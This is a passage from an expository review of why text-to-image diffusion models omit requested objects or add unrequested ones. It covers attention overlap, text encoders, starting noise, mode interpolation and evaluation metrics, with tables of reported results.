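| Intersection over union | $\sum pq/(p+q)$ | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Squared distance between centres | $\lVert c_p-c_q\rVert^2$ | 0.64 | 0 |
| Symmetric KL divergence | $\frac{1}{2}\sum\left[p\log(p/q)+q\log(q/p)\right]$ | 1.76 | 0 |
| Clustering compactness | average of $\max(p,q)$ | 0.90 | 0.50 |

More overlap raises the first measure and lowers the other three. Rescaling removes the overall strength of each map, which helps distinguish this explanation from weak attention.

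Marioriyad and colleagues first compared all the measures with how well Stable Diffusion 1.4 did on 190 two-object prompts. Weak attention and spread-out attention were both associated with missing objects, but overlapping attention was more strongly associated with them.

Such a correlation could arise even if overlap did not cause omissions. If no dog forms, the word "dog" may match the cat instead, so the omission would cause the overlap. A third factor, such as unfavorable starting noise, could also cause both.

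They therefore changed the overlap while the image was forming. Each of the four measures became a loss, a number that the program tries to reduce, with the sign reversed for the three measures that fall as overlap rises. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the program adjusted the unfinished image $z_t$:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \alpha\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the gradient $\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Because the model and the prompt stayed the same, if the finished images contain more of the requested objects, the adjustment caused it. Observing the maps alone could not establish this.

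The main test used 1,275 new two-object prompts. People rated each requested object as fully visible, partly visible or missing. The study reports one average that gives half credit for partly visible objects and another that gives none. The first three columns of figures below are derived from these averages, and the last comes from a program that answers questions about images.

| Method | Fully visible | Partly visible | Missing | Images with both objects |
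|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 54.7% | 5.6% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 57.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 76.5% |
| KL divergence loss | 66.3% | 23.2% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| Clustering compactness loss | 66.4% | 22.8% | 10.8% | 84.6% |
| Intersection over union loss | 67.6% | 21.8% | 10.6% | 85.3% |
| Centre distance loss | 70.2% | 21.2% | 8.6% | 88.2% |

All four losses greatly reduced the number of missing objects. The gain looks smaller in the human ratings than in the program's answers, because about half of the recovered objects were only partly visible. The centre distance loss also raised the share of images with both objects from 76.2% to 90.4% in Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model. When prompts asked for four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced all of them in only 32.8% of images, even with the better of the two losses tested.

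Attend-and-Excite, an earlier method, is the closest test here of whether weak attention causes missing objects. It strengthens the peak attention of whichever requested object has the weakest peak. It also recovered many missing objects, but nearly all of them were only partly visible. This suggests that overlap matters more than weak attention.

Still, the title's claim that overlap "is responsible" is too strong. The study reports no results for a loss based on average strength alone or spread alone. When the researchers added average strength to the centre distance loss, the share of images with both objects rose only from 88.2% to 89.8%. That suggests strength matters little once overlap is low, but strengthening attention might also reduce overlap, and the two effects are hard to separate. Adjusting the unfinished image can also change things other than overlap.

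Chang and colleagues offer some evidence that the balance of attention between words matters. They took prompts that had failed and described the neglected object more specifically. Adding a description, such as changing "donut" to "hollow-centered donut", reduced the error rate by 26.9%. Using a more specific noun, such as "eagle" instead of "bird", reduced it by 24.6%. The difference in attention between the objects shrank in 80.9% of the images that became correct and in 29.0% of those that stayed wrong. The changed words caused the repairs, but the attention figures are again correlations, because the word "donut" may get more attention once a donut appears in the image.

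### What the text encoder loses

Some of the imbalance between competing objects arises before the denoiser starts. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" therefore contains some information about the cat, but the vector for "cat" contains none about the dog.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of word order by swapping the two animals in each of their 400 prompts and keeping the seeds the same. In the original order, the first animal appeared alone in 46% of images and the second in 20%. After the swap, the animal now named first appeared alone in 47% and the other in 22%. Word order itself therefore affects which animal appears.

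They also hid some of the encoded words from the denoiser. In the table, the cat and the dog stand for all the pairs.

| Hidden words | Only the cat | Only the dog | Both | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| "a cat and" | 3% | 82% | 3% | 9% |
| "and a dog" | 89% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| The whole prompt | 33% | 42% | 3% | 18% |

In the last row, the denoiser received none of the five words, yet 96% of the images contained a requested animal or a blend. CLIP adds special tokens after the prompt, and because they come last, their vectors can contain information about every word before them. A word can therefore affect the image even when its own token receives no attention.

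In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the vector for "dog" with one from the prompt "a photo of a dog", which contained no cat information. The ratio of images with only the first animal to images with only the second fell from 2.3 to 1.45, but the share of images with both animals also fell, from 12% to 7%. The mixing of information in CLIP helps to explain why the cat is usually the one that appears when the other animal is missing, but removing it from one word doesn't make images with both animals more common. Similarly, a method that adjusted the vectors gradually produced a much better balance between the animals but almost no increase in images that showed both.

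CLIP may also link related words too weakly. It learned to match whole images with whole captions, which it can often do just by recognising which things a caption mentions. If the encoded prompt doesn't make clear that "green" belongs to "apple" in "a green apple and a red ball", the image model may swap the colours. Marioriyad and colleagues suspect that CLIP's poor handling of such combinations is an overlooked cause of missing objects too, though they didn't test this.

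Some apparent binding errors occur because an object is missing. If a model leaves out a requested red ball, recovering the ball can also correct the colour. On 100 prompts about colour, the centre distance loss raised the success rate of Stable Diffusion 2 from 59.75% to 73.75%, although it acted only on the words for objects.

### When a familiar object takes over

In the examples so far, the model replaces the dog with a cat that the user also requested. Models can also replace a requested object with something the prompt never mentions. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, asked several models for "a tea cup of iced coke" and got iced coke in a glass. They call this latent concept misalignment. The latent concept is the glass, which usually appears with iced coke in training images.

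The same kind of association can add an unrequested rider to a horse. But a drink needs only one container, so here the glass replaces the requested cup.

To find more examples, Zhao and colleagues started with 50 pairs of concepts and had GPT-3.5 suggest others, such as drinks in unusual containers and animals in the wrong habitat. They generated 20 images for each of 499 pairs, and people judged the results. For 272 pairs, none of the images was correct. The researchers classed 173 of these as latent concept misalignment and the rest as more ordinary failures. Because they looked for difficult combinations, these numbers don't measure how common such substitutions are in everyday use.

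Attend-and-Excite hardly helped with the 173 pairs. That makes sense if the glass causes the problem, because the prompt has no word for it and so there is no attention map to weaken. Anole, an autoregressive model, did little better, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to diffusion models.

Changing the order of generation was more effective. Zhao and colleagues first gave Stable Diffusion XL only the concept it tended to lose, such as the tea cup, then switched to the full prompt. With this method, more than half of the pairs produced at least one correct image in 20. Like the staged prompts that kept the howling wolf in daylight, this suggests that the familiar scene forms early in generation. However, the method could repeat the second stage up to three times, and the extra attempts may account for some of its success.

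DALL-E 3 improved on the pairs about as much without this method. Its detailed training captions may be one reason, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. In July 2024, Zhao and colleagues tried the tea cup again with Stable Diffusion 3 and the latest versions of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. All three still did poorly with the plain prompt, but an elaborate one written by GPT-4 helped DALL-E 3 somewhat.

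### Omissions in models with joint attention

Models with joint attention, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, still leave out requested objects. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Enhancing MMDiT-Based Text-to-Image Models for Similar Subject Generation* that Stable Diffusion 3 handles most combinations of objects much better than its predecessors, but that its success rate can fall below 20% when the objects are similar. They examined the part of joint attention that connects words with image regions and identified three problems.

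Three problems can cause a model to leave out or replace a requested object. The first, a familiar one, is that words such as "duck" and "goose" attract attention to the same place. The second is the order in which layers distinguish objects. For a prompt with a bear and a panda, layers 5 to 8 mixed up the animals. Layers 9 to 12 distinguished them, but the image still showed two pandas. The third arises because Stable Diffusion 3 combines tokens from two text encoders, CLIP and T5. For "a cat and a dog", the two sets of tokens sometimes indicated different positions for each animal. These diagnoses rest largely on example maps, although a method that targeted all three problems early in generation succeeded much more often than existing methods.

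FLUX.1 takes its text tokens only from T5, according to *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025). T5's encoder processes text in both directions, so its encoding of a word can reflect the words that come after it. FLUX.1 still omits requested objects, so CLIP's left-to-right processing can't be the general cause of omissions.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) measured how the success rates of two such models change as prompts name more objects, and tested a way to correct omissions.

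| Model | Two objects | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 81% | 63% | 44% | 29% | 18% |
| FLUX.1-dev with the remedy | 92% | 71% | 64% | 40% | 40% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 82% | 72% | 59% | 38% | 24% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the remedy | 89% | 80% | 68% | 46% | 35% |

FLUX.1-dev draws both objects 81% of the time when a prompt asks for two. If it drew each object independently, it would have a 90% chance of drawing each one and a 53% chance of drawing all six in a six-object prompt. The actual figure for six is 18%, so objects still interfere with one another. Both models date from 2024, and the newest systems may do considerably better or fail for different reasons. In Qwen-Image, for example, most of the image-to-text attention goes to formatting tokens, so direct competition between "cat" and "dog" may matter less.

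The remedy relies on the two-way influence between text and image in joint attention. The vector for "dog" changes as the image develops, so it can contain information about whether a dog has appeared. Baek and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from such vectors whether the finished image would contain the object. They trained one for each attention head, a small unit that computes its own attention weights, and the best classifier was right 91% of the time.

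They then calculated the average difference between the vectors of missing and present objects. During the first half of generation, they pushed the vectors of requested objects further towards "missing". A stronger signal that an object is missing apparently leads the later layers to draw it. Pushing the vectors in the opposite direction reduced FLUX's success rate from 81% to 72% with two objects and from 18% to 2% with six.

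Baek and colleagues tested 100 failed images, each missing a requested object. When they strengthened the signal for the missing object's word, the object appeared in 70% of the new images, compared with only 14% when they strengthened the signal for objects already present. The signal for an individual word therefore affects whether its object appears. This doesn't rule out competition between words, since strengthening a word's signal may simply help it compete with the others.

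Some of the improvement comes from pushing the vectors at all, whatever the direction. A random push raised FLUX's success rate with six objects from 18% to 30%, which is more than half of the gain from the real remedy. Some of the benefit of the overlap losses may likewise come from simply disturbing the process. Comparing them with random adjustments of the same size would test this. The vector remedy also sometimes makes FLUX draw extra copies of an object, so fixing an omission can make the count wrong.

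## How the starting noise changes what appears

Suppose a user runs the prompt "a horse in a field" with ten seeds and gets a rider in six of the images. The model and the prompt are the same every time, so the difference must come from the starting noise.

Many samplers, the programs that run the denoising loop, involve no chance beyond the starting noise. The image $x$ is then a fixed function of the starting noise $z$ and the prompt $c$:

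$$x = G(z, c)$$

Each possible starting noise leads either to a horse with a rider or to a horse without one, and a 60% chance of a rider means that 60% of the noises lead to a rider. (Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, but the seed fixes that noise too.)

Researchers can estimate how likely a prompt is to produce a rider by running it with many seeds and counting the share of images that contain one. To see what the noise contributes, they can instead keep the seed fixed, change the prompt, and look for what stays the same across the images.

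But a single fixed seed doesn't isolate the effect of a word, as with the lemon cake that Hertz and colleagues replaced. Suppose "a horse in a field" and "a brown horse in a field" each produce riders 60% of the time, and the outcomes are independent. For 48% of seeds (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), a rider will appear in only one of the two images, even though "brown" has no effect on the overall rate. Images from the same seed usually have something in common, so the real figure is probably lower, but separating the effect of the word from that of the seed still takes many seeds and prompts.

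### Noise patches that attract objects

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined 20,000 starting noises with 25 prompts in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*. ChatGPT wrote the prompts, five for each of five kinds of object (for example, "A sports ball sits on a sandy beach"). An object detector located the requested object in each image. With some noises, the object appeared in nearly the same place whatever the prompt. The researchers call the region of noise responsible a "trigger patch". "Noise patch" is a less confusing name, because these patches occur by chance in ordinary noise and have nothing to do with backdoors or their triggers.

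To measure how much an object's position varied, they took the centre $(x_i, y_i)$ of the detected object in each image from one noise and averaged the horizontal and vertical variances:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\left[\text{Var}(x_i) + \text{Var}(y_i)\right]$$

Despite its name, "trigger entropy" ($H$) is a variance of the object's position. It is 0 if the object never moves and 50 if the object alternates between two places 20 units apart horizontally. With the five sports-ball prompts, nearly 10% of the noises (about 2,000) had an $H$ close to 0, meaning that the ball appeared in almost the same place every time.

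Because a model might tend to place balls in the middle of the picture whatever the starting noise, the researchers tested whether the patches themselves mattered by pasting them into other noise samples. They counted a success when the detected object covered more than 75% of the pasted region.

| Pasted into the noise | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Natural patches with the lowest $H$ | 44.5% |
| Fresh noise with the same mean and variance | 8.5% |
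| Random baseline | 1.0% |
| Artificial noise, standard deviation 0.8 | 8.5% |
| Artificial noise, standard deviation 1.2 | 29.0% |
| Artificial noise, standard deviation 1.5 | 90.0% |
| Noise mixed with a moderate sine wave | 49.0% |

The study describes its random baseline in two ways, so 8.5% is the safer comparison. By that comparison, the natural patches worked about five times as often as fresh noise, which is causal evidence that a patch can attract an object to its location. The patches still failed more than half the time, so the surrounding noise and the prompt must matter too.

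The patches seem to attract objects because they are statistical outliers. Patches from under the objects differed clearly from randomly chosen ones in a statistical test, while two sets of random patches did not differ from each other. The more unusual the patches were, the less the objects moved. The artificial patches support this explanation, since normal starting noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a patch with a standard deviation of 1.5 nearly always attracted an object.

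Ban and colleagues also trained a detector to predict an object's position from the noise alone. It scored 0.325 on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.596 for a well-known detector on ordinary photographs. A detector trained with the positions shuffled among the noise samples still scored 0.201, presumably because objects tend to appear near the centre. The noise therefore adds information, but much of the score comes from where the model tends to place objects regardless of the noise. A version that also had to name the object scored only 0.091. The researchers conclude that a patch of noise influences where an object goes but not what it is. In one example, the same patch could hold a bear or a baseball glove.

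To test what happens when the noise and the prompt disagree, the researchers requested objects "on the right side" using three noises: one with a strong patch on the right, one with a strong patch on the left, and one with several scattered patches.

| Noise patch | Object on the right | Object on the left | Objects on both sides | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 23.9% |
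| Left | 35.0% | 32.5% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| Scattered | 25.0% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 53.7% |

With the patch on the left, the object's position was almost as likely to match the noise as the prompt. Each row uses only one starting noise, so the exact percentages may not generalise. Discarding starting noises until the detector predicted an object on the requested side raised correct placement from 57.08% to 83.64% across 5,000 images.

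These experiments provide less evidence about whether a patch also attracts unrequested objects, because the main dataset recorded only the requested one. The images with objects on both sides hint that it might, since their prompts named only one object. Perhaps a second patch gave the extra object a place to form, but testing this would require recording every object in the images.

### Seeds that get the count right

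If the noise affects the layout, some seeds should leave more room than others for several objects. Li, Le and colleagues (2024) tested this with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*. They generated 480 images with each of five seeds, using prompts that asked for four objects. The best seed produced the right number in 41.0% of images and the worst in 28.3%. With new kinds of object, the gap was wider, at 38.3% against 17.5%.

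Layout may explain why some seeds are more accurate than others. Some tend to spread objects over a grid, while others squeeze them into a small area, where some objects go missing. For prompts requesting two objects, 14 of 16 images were correct with seed 50, but only 3 of 16 with seed 23.

The researchers then ranked 100 seeds separately for each number of objects, using 30,000 images in which a vision-language model counted the objects. They tested the best three seeds for each number on 600 new prompts. They also generated 2,400 images with the best seeds, corrected the prompts to match the images, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting pairs. The fine-tuned model works with any seed.

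| Objects requested | Random seeds | Best three seeds | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 75.0% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Three | 43.3% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Four | 29.2% | 39.2% | 37.5% |
| Five | 23.3% | 21.7% | 37.5% |
| Six | 16.7% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| All | 37.5% | 43.0% | 51.3% |

Selecting seeds helped mainly with three and four objects. Each object count was tested on 120 prompts, so the small losses for two and five objects may be chance. Fine-tuning did better, but most of its gain doesn't depend on good seeds, since the same procedure with random seeds reached 49.2%. GPT-4o counted the objects for the table, and human counts for the original and fine-tuned models gave similar results.

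Selecting seeds adds no time to each generation once someone has ranked them, but it limits variety. With three permitted seeds and fixed settings, a user can get only three different images from a prompt. Across many prompts the loss of diversity was modest, as the share of reference images that resemble something in the new set fell from 76.7% to 73.9%.

### Adjusting the noise before generation

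A program can also change the starting noise to suit the prompt. *CoCoNO* (Sundaram, Pal and colleagues, 2024) does this in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to try to prevent objects from going missing or blending together.

1. The program draws random noise and runs one denoising step.
2. It divides the unfinished image into segments using self-attention, which links locations in the image with one another. It then matches each requested object with a segment.
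3. It calculates two losses. One is high if an object has no segment of its own, and the other is high if an object's attention spills into another object's segment.
4. It adjusts the mean and spread of the noise to reduce these losses, while a third term keeps the noise close to the normal distribution that the model expects.
5. It repeats the process until the losses are low, then generates the image as usual.

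For a prompt naming a cat and a dog, let $o_i$ be the overlap between object $i$'s attention and its segment. The loss for missing segments is

$$L = 1 - \min_i o_i$$

If the dog has no segment, its overlap is 0 and the loss is 1, however well the cat is doing.

Plain Stable Diffusion averaged 0.60 when a VLM scored how well its images matched their prompts. Adding the loss for missing segments raised the average to 0.71, and adding both losses raised it to 0.76. In a user study comparing CoCoNO with three other methods, participants chose CoCoNO's images 72.6% of the time. InitNO, an earlier method that also optimises the starting noise, came second with 11.4%.

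The average generation time rose from 7.71 to 17.21 seconds. Some noises are hard to improve, so after too many failed steps the program draws new noise and starts again. Part of the gain may therefore come from selecting noise rather than adjusting it. In either case, the improvement comes from the noise, because the model and prompt stay the same and the program doesn't intervene once normal generation begins. But the scores measure the overall match, not how many missing objects the method restored.

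### Wrong counts without a prompt

When a model draws five eggs instead of six, it may have misinterpreted the number in the prompt or failed to draw that many. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ruled out the first explanation by using models without prompts. The models were trained on three sets of images. Images in the first set had at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, those in the second had at most one mug, one apple and one clock, and those in the third showed only hands with five fingers. Any other count in a generated image was an error.

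| Sampler | Shapes, wrong count | Household objects, wrong count | Hands, wrong count | Hands too flawed to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 25 steps | 3.47% | 9.95% | 12.95% | 18.06% |
| Fast, 100 steps | 2.32% | 8.90% | 14.55% | 10.63% |
| Original, 1,000 steps | 0.64% | 4.99% | 10.75% | 2.39% |

With the fast sampler, more steps reduced errors for shapes and household objects but seemed to increase them for hands. Much of that increase is probably because extra steps left fewer hands too flawed for their fingers to be counted, so more hands could be marked wrong. Among countable hands, the share with the wrong number of fingers barely changed, from 15.8% to 16.3%.

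The researchers also replaced the random starting noise with training images to which they had added heavy noise, which is closer to what the model saw in training. At 25 steps, this reduced the error rate from 3.47% to 2.43% for shapes, but only from 12.95% to 12.71% for hands. Unsuitable starting noise therefore seems to explain few of the extra fingers. Fu and colleagues also prompted Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for hands and found that the sampler and the number of steps affected finger counts in similar ways.

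### Samples between groups of training examples

A model trained only on five-fingered hands can still draw six fingers, so copying the proportions of its training data can't fully explain such errors. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) propose that models sometimes produce samples in the empty space between groups of training examples, called modes. They call this mode interpolation.

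In the simplest experiment, researchers trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers instead of images. The numbers were clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. When the model generated 100 million new numbers, a small fraction fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 meant fewer samples fell in the wider gap. More training data and more denoising steps also reduced the number of samples between clusters. In two dimensions, with 25 clusters in a grid, these stray samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

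The cause appears to be a sharp jump that the network can't reproduce. Suppose the data consists of just two equally common values, 1 and 2, and a noisy value $x$ contains noise with standard deviation $s$. The best average guess of the original value is

$$\hat{x}_0 = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-1.5)/s^2}}$$

At $x = 1.52$, this guess is 1.62 when $s = 0.2$, but almost exactly 2 when $s = 0.05$. With $s$ still at 0.05, it is almost exactly 1 at $x = 1.48$. So near the end of denoising, a tiny change in $x$ should switch the guess from one value to the other. A neural network learns a smoother curve, so values near the middle can stay there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the exact ones for their clusters, the in-between samples disappeared, which is strong evidence for the explanation in this toy case.

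For images, the evidence is less direct. The researchers trained a model on pictures that had at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, each in its own column. About 5% of the generated pictures contained two shapes of the same kind. Averaging two training pictures pixel by pixel would give faint overlapping shapes rather than two clear squares, so the researchers argue that the interpolation happens in the model's internal representation. They support this with a two-dimensional map of that representation, but such maps can distort distances. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands also generated hands with extra or missing fingers, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

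### Detecting samples in the gaps

A sample stuck between two modes should keep changing late in the process. At each step, the program can estimate the finished image, $\hat{x}_0^{(i)}$. Aithal and colleagues measure how much these estimates vary over a chosen window of $n$ steps:

$$\text{Hal}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\hat{x}_0^{(i)} - \bar{x}_0\right)^2$$

where $\bar{x}_0$ is the average estimate. For the shapes, a threshold on this number removed 95% of the impossible images and kept 95% of the valid ones. For hands, it removed 80% and kept 81%.

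Those figures are less impressive when errors are rare. If 50 of 1,000 shape images had errors, the filter would remove about 48 of those and about 48 good images.

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) changed the starting noise slightly 32 times and measured how much the finished image varied. On 128 generated hands, this measure distinguished correct from faulty images slightly better than the variation over time did. It requires a lot of computation because each change means generating another image.

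An estimate of local intrinsic dimension did better still. This dimension is roughly the number of independent ways an image can change while staying within what the model can produce. The researchers suggest that faulty hands can vary in ways they shouldn't, such as in the number of fingers. The measure can also help reduce these faults. When they steered generation towards a lower dimension, the share of faulty hands fell from 29.3% to 9.0%.

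The method transfers less well to large text-to-image models. For one prompt that often led Stable Diffusion XL to draw hands incorrectly, it reduced the error rate from 77.1% to 53.1% across 64 images. No single setting worked for every case. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that a normal hand in front of an intricate background can have the same dimension as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain one.

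### Drawing each part separately

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* that impossible combinations may also arise because a model draws each part of an image well without coordinating the parts. One experiment used rows of 16 brackets, with an even number of left brackets and an even number of right brackets. The model soon drew clear brackets, but about half of its rows broke this rule, as one would expect if each bracket were chosen by a coin toss.

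Another experiment used images of four handwritten digits in which the top two added up to the same total as the bottom two. In a U-Net, the type of network in early Stable Diffusion models, more than 75% of the influence on one digit's region always came from that region itself, and only 20.6% of the generated images obeyed the rule. About 90% of the images from a transformer, a design closer to that of newer models, obeyed it, but almost all of these reproduced combinations from the training data.

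The same process could produce six well-formed fingers if the model generates each finger without accounting for the total number. Lu and colleagues measured the process on symbols rather than hands, so this explanation is a hypothesis. It is compatible with mode interpolation, because a model could both smooth over sharp boundaries and coordinate distant parts poorly.

### Extra fingers and plausible riders

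Mode interpolation could explain additions that are practically absent from the training data, such as a sixth finger or a shape that combines incompatible parts. However, in-between samples are not always mistakes. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier work on deliberately steering models towards combinations of attributes absent from their training data.

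Riders on horses, pedestrians on streets and moons above howling wolves don't need this explanation, because they are common in training pictures. In these cases the seed selects one of several ordinary kinds of picture. The detection signals would probably miss such additions, since generation can converge on a rider as firmly as on an empty saddle. Wrong counts can belong to either group. A hand with six fingers is anatomically wrong, but a bowl with four apples is normal even if the user asked for three.

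## Counting additions and omissions

Most programs that score generated images start from the prompt. For "a dog and an umbrella", such a program looks for a dog, looks for an umbrella, and reports the share of requested objects that it found. With $P$ for the objects in the prompt and $I$ for those in the image, as before, the score is

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{|P \cap I|}{|P|}$$

The image with a dog, a tree and a cat scores 50%. An image with only a dog and an umbrella scores 100%, and it would still score 100% with a tree, a cat and any number of other additions, because the formula doesn't count them.

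Kasaei and Rohban call alignment a lower bound on a model's performance and the measurement of additions an upper bound. These terms are loose because neither number limits the other.

### Questions, detectors and scene graphs

Many established scores are elaborate versions of this formula, and *InfiHall-Bench* (Qiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes several. TIFA turns a prompt into questions with known answers and has an image-reading model answer the questions. GenEval uses an object detector to check the presence, number, position and colour of what the prompt requested. A detector could easily list everything else it found, but the score does not use that list.

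An alignment score can catch an unwanted object if the prompt mentions it. For example, a fourth dog is an error if the prompt asks for exactly three, as is an elephant if the prompt asks for a street without one. GenAI-Bench, a 2024 test set, has a category for negation, and Qiao and colleagues ran it on old and new generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.612 overall and Infinity-8B, a recent autoregressive model, scored 0.796, but their negation scores were almost identical, at 0.492 and 0.491. The rise in the overall score hid the lack of measured progress on negation, though the scoring program may itself handle negation badly.

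Whole-image similarity scores, such as CLIP-score, compare a vector computed from the prompt with one computed from the image. An unrequested brass band could lower the score, but so could a wrong colour or an odd camera angle, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

A program that is supposed to find additions has to start from the image. The agent in *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* works in four steps:

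1. A detector finds the main objects in the image.
2. A VLM describes the colour, shape and texture of each object and some of the relations between them. The result is a scene graph, a structured list of objects, properties and relations.
3. Another program parses the prompt, and a language model turns the result into questions.
4. A language model answers the questions from the scene graph alone, and a set of rules converts the wrong answers into error types and a score.

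The researchers compared the reported errors with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the program reports. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.81 for omissions, depending on the language model, and between 0.33 and 0.45 for extraneous objects. If both shares were 45%, more than half of the reported extraneous objects would be false, and the program would miss more than half of the real ones.

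The labels may account for some of that weakness. The paper gives criteria for unreasonable additions, but it reports that its human raters reached no consensus on which extra objects were disruptive, and it discusses the question qualitatively instead. That disagreement limits how closely a program can match the ratings. The seven-point scale for the human ratings also gave additions little weight. An image whose only fault was an unmentioned object received 6 points, while one that lacked a requested object received at most 3. Because each image received a single grade, the grade for an image with a missing umbrella and an extra cat reflected only the missing umbrella.

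### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks have mostly made the prompts harder. *InfiHall-Bench* has 411 prompts that each combine about four requirements, such as a colour, a position and an action. Qiao and colleagues argue that older test sets no longer separate strong models, since three versions of Infinity scored between 0.513 and 0.524 on the complex prompts of T2I-CompBench. But they define hallucination as contradicting or omitting something the prompt states, so even a strange addition doesn't count unless it contradicts the prompt.

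Users often ask for words to appear in an image, such as on a sign or poster, and the model may treat those words as a description of the scene. Asking for a café sign that reads "Ocean" might add waves to the image. The benchmark in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) measures such additions with 72 prompt templates, each with a slot for the words. If the surroundings change systematically when only the words change, the words are responsible. This is a stronger test than comparing a single image with its prompt, but it covers only additions that come from written text.

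*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) provides a general count. It tested four commercial systems on 48 difficult prompts, all descriptions of real photographs. For each image, GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a list of criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the image met them. The error codes include one for missing requested elements and one for elements the model invented.

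| System | Overall score | Invented elements | Missing elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 84.8 | 9 | 7 or fewer |
| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 7 or fewer | 4 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | 12 | 24 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | 15 | 12 or fewer |

The published breakdown lists only each system's most common errors, so some entries are upper limits. It still shows differences between systems with similar overall scores. Ideogram and Hunyuan are 2.4 points apart overall, but Ideogram left out at least twice as many requested elements.

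These are small counts of verdicts, not objects, from one image per prompt. In one example, a single yes-or-no criterion covered all extraneous people, vehicles, signs, text, watermarks and logos, so one stray car would count the same as ten. Abdoli and colleagues, who work for the company Perle, didn't check the verdicts against human judgements, and the judge belongs to the same model family as the winner. The prompts are also detailed, which leaves less for a model to fill in, and a short prompt such as "a horse" might produce a very different balance of errors.

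### One number for both errors

Jaccard hallucination counts additions and omissions together. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, define it for $N$ images as

$$H_J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{|P_i \cap I_i|}{|P_i \cup I_i|}\right)$$

The fraction is the number of objects that appear in both the prompt and the image, divided by the number of distinct objects that appear in either. The image of a dog, a tree and a cat shares only the dog with its prompt, out of four objects in total (dog, umbrella, tree and cat), so it scores $1 - 1/4 = 0.75$. A perfect match scores 0, and an image with nothing in common with its prompt scores 1.

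Separate rates are just as easy to compute:

$$\text{omission rate} = \frac{|P \setminus I|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{addition rate} = \frac{|I \setminus P|}{|I|}$$

The first is one minus the alignment score. The second resembles CHAIR, a 2018 measure for image captions, which the survey by Chen and colleagues describes as the share of hallucinated objects among all the objects a caption mentions. Three invented examples show what the Jaccard score hides:

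| Objects in the prompt | Objects in the image | Jaccard hallucination | Omission rate | Addition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, umbrella | Dog, tree, cat | 0.75 | 50% | 67% |
| Dog, umbrella, ball, kite | Dog | 0.75 | 75% | 0% |
| Dog | Dog, tree, cat, bench | 0.75 | 0% | 75% |

The second image ignores most of the request, and the third fulfils it and adds some scenery. With $o$ for the omission rate and $a$ for the addition rate, the score of any image that shares at least one object with its prompt is

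$$1 - \frac{1}{\frac{1}{1-o} + \frac{1}{1-a} - 1}$$

Exchanging $o$ and $a$ leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't distinguish omissions from additions. The score also depends on how much the prompt specifies. If every requested object appears, one unrequested tree gives a score of 0.5 when the prompt names only a dog, but 0.2 when it names four objects.

### The 2023 experiment

Vice and colleagues tested the measure on four models and on two deliberately biased versions of each. One version favoured the brands McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola when a prompt mentioned a burger, coffee or a drink. The more extreme version could show the brands even when the prompt contained no such word. The researchers generated 72,709 images from two sets of prompts. The model BLIP captioned each image, and a program compared the caption's words with the prompt's.

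The general test used 369 prompts about everyday objects and professions:

| Model | Untouched | Biased by certain words | Extremely biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.656 | 0.713 | 0.787 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.682 |
| Kandinsky | 0.639 | 0.747 | 0.965 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.895 |

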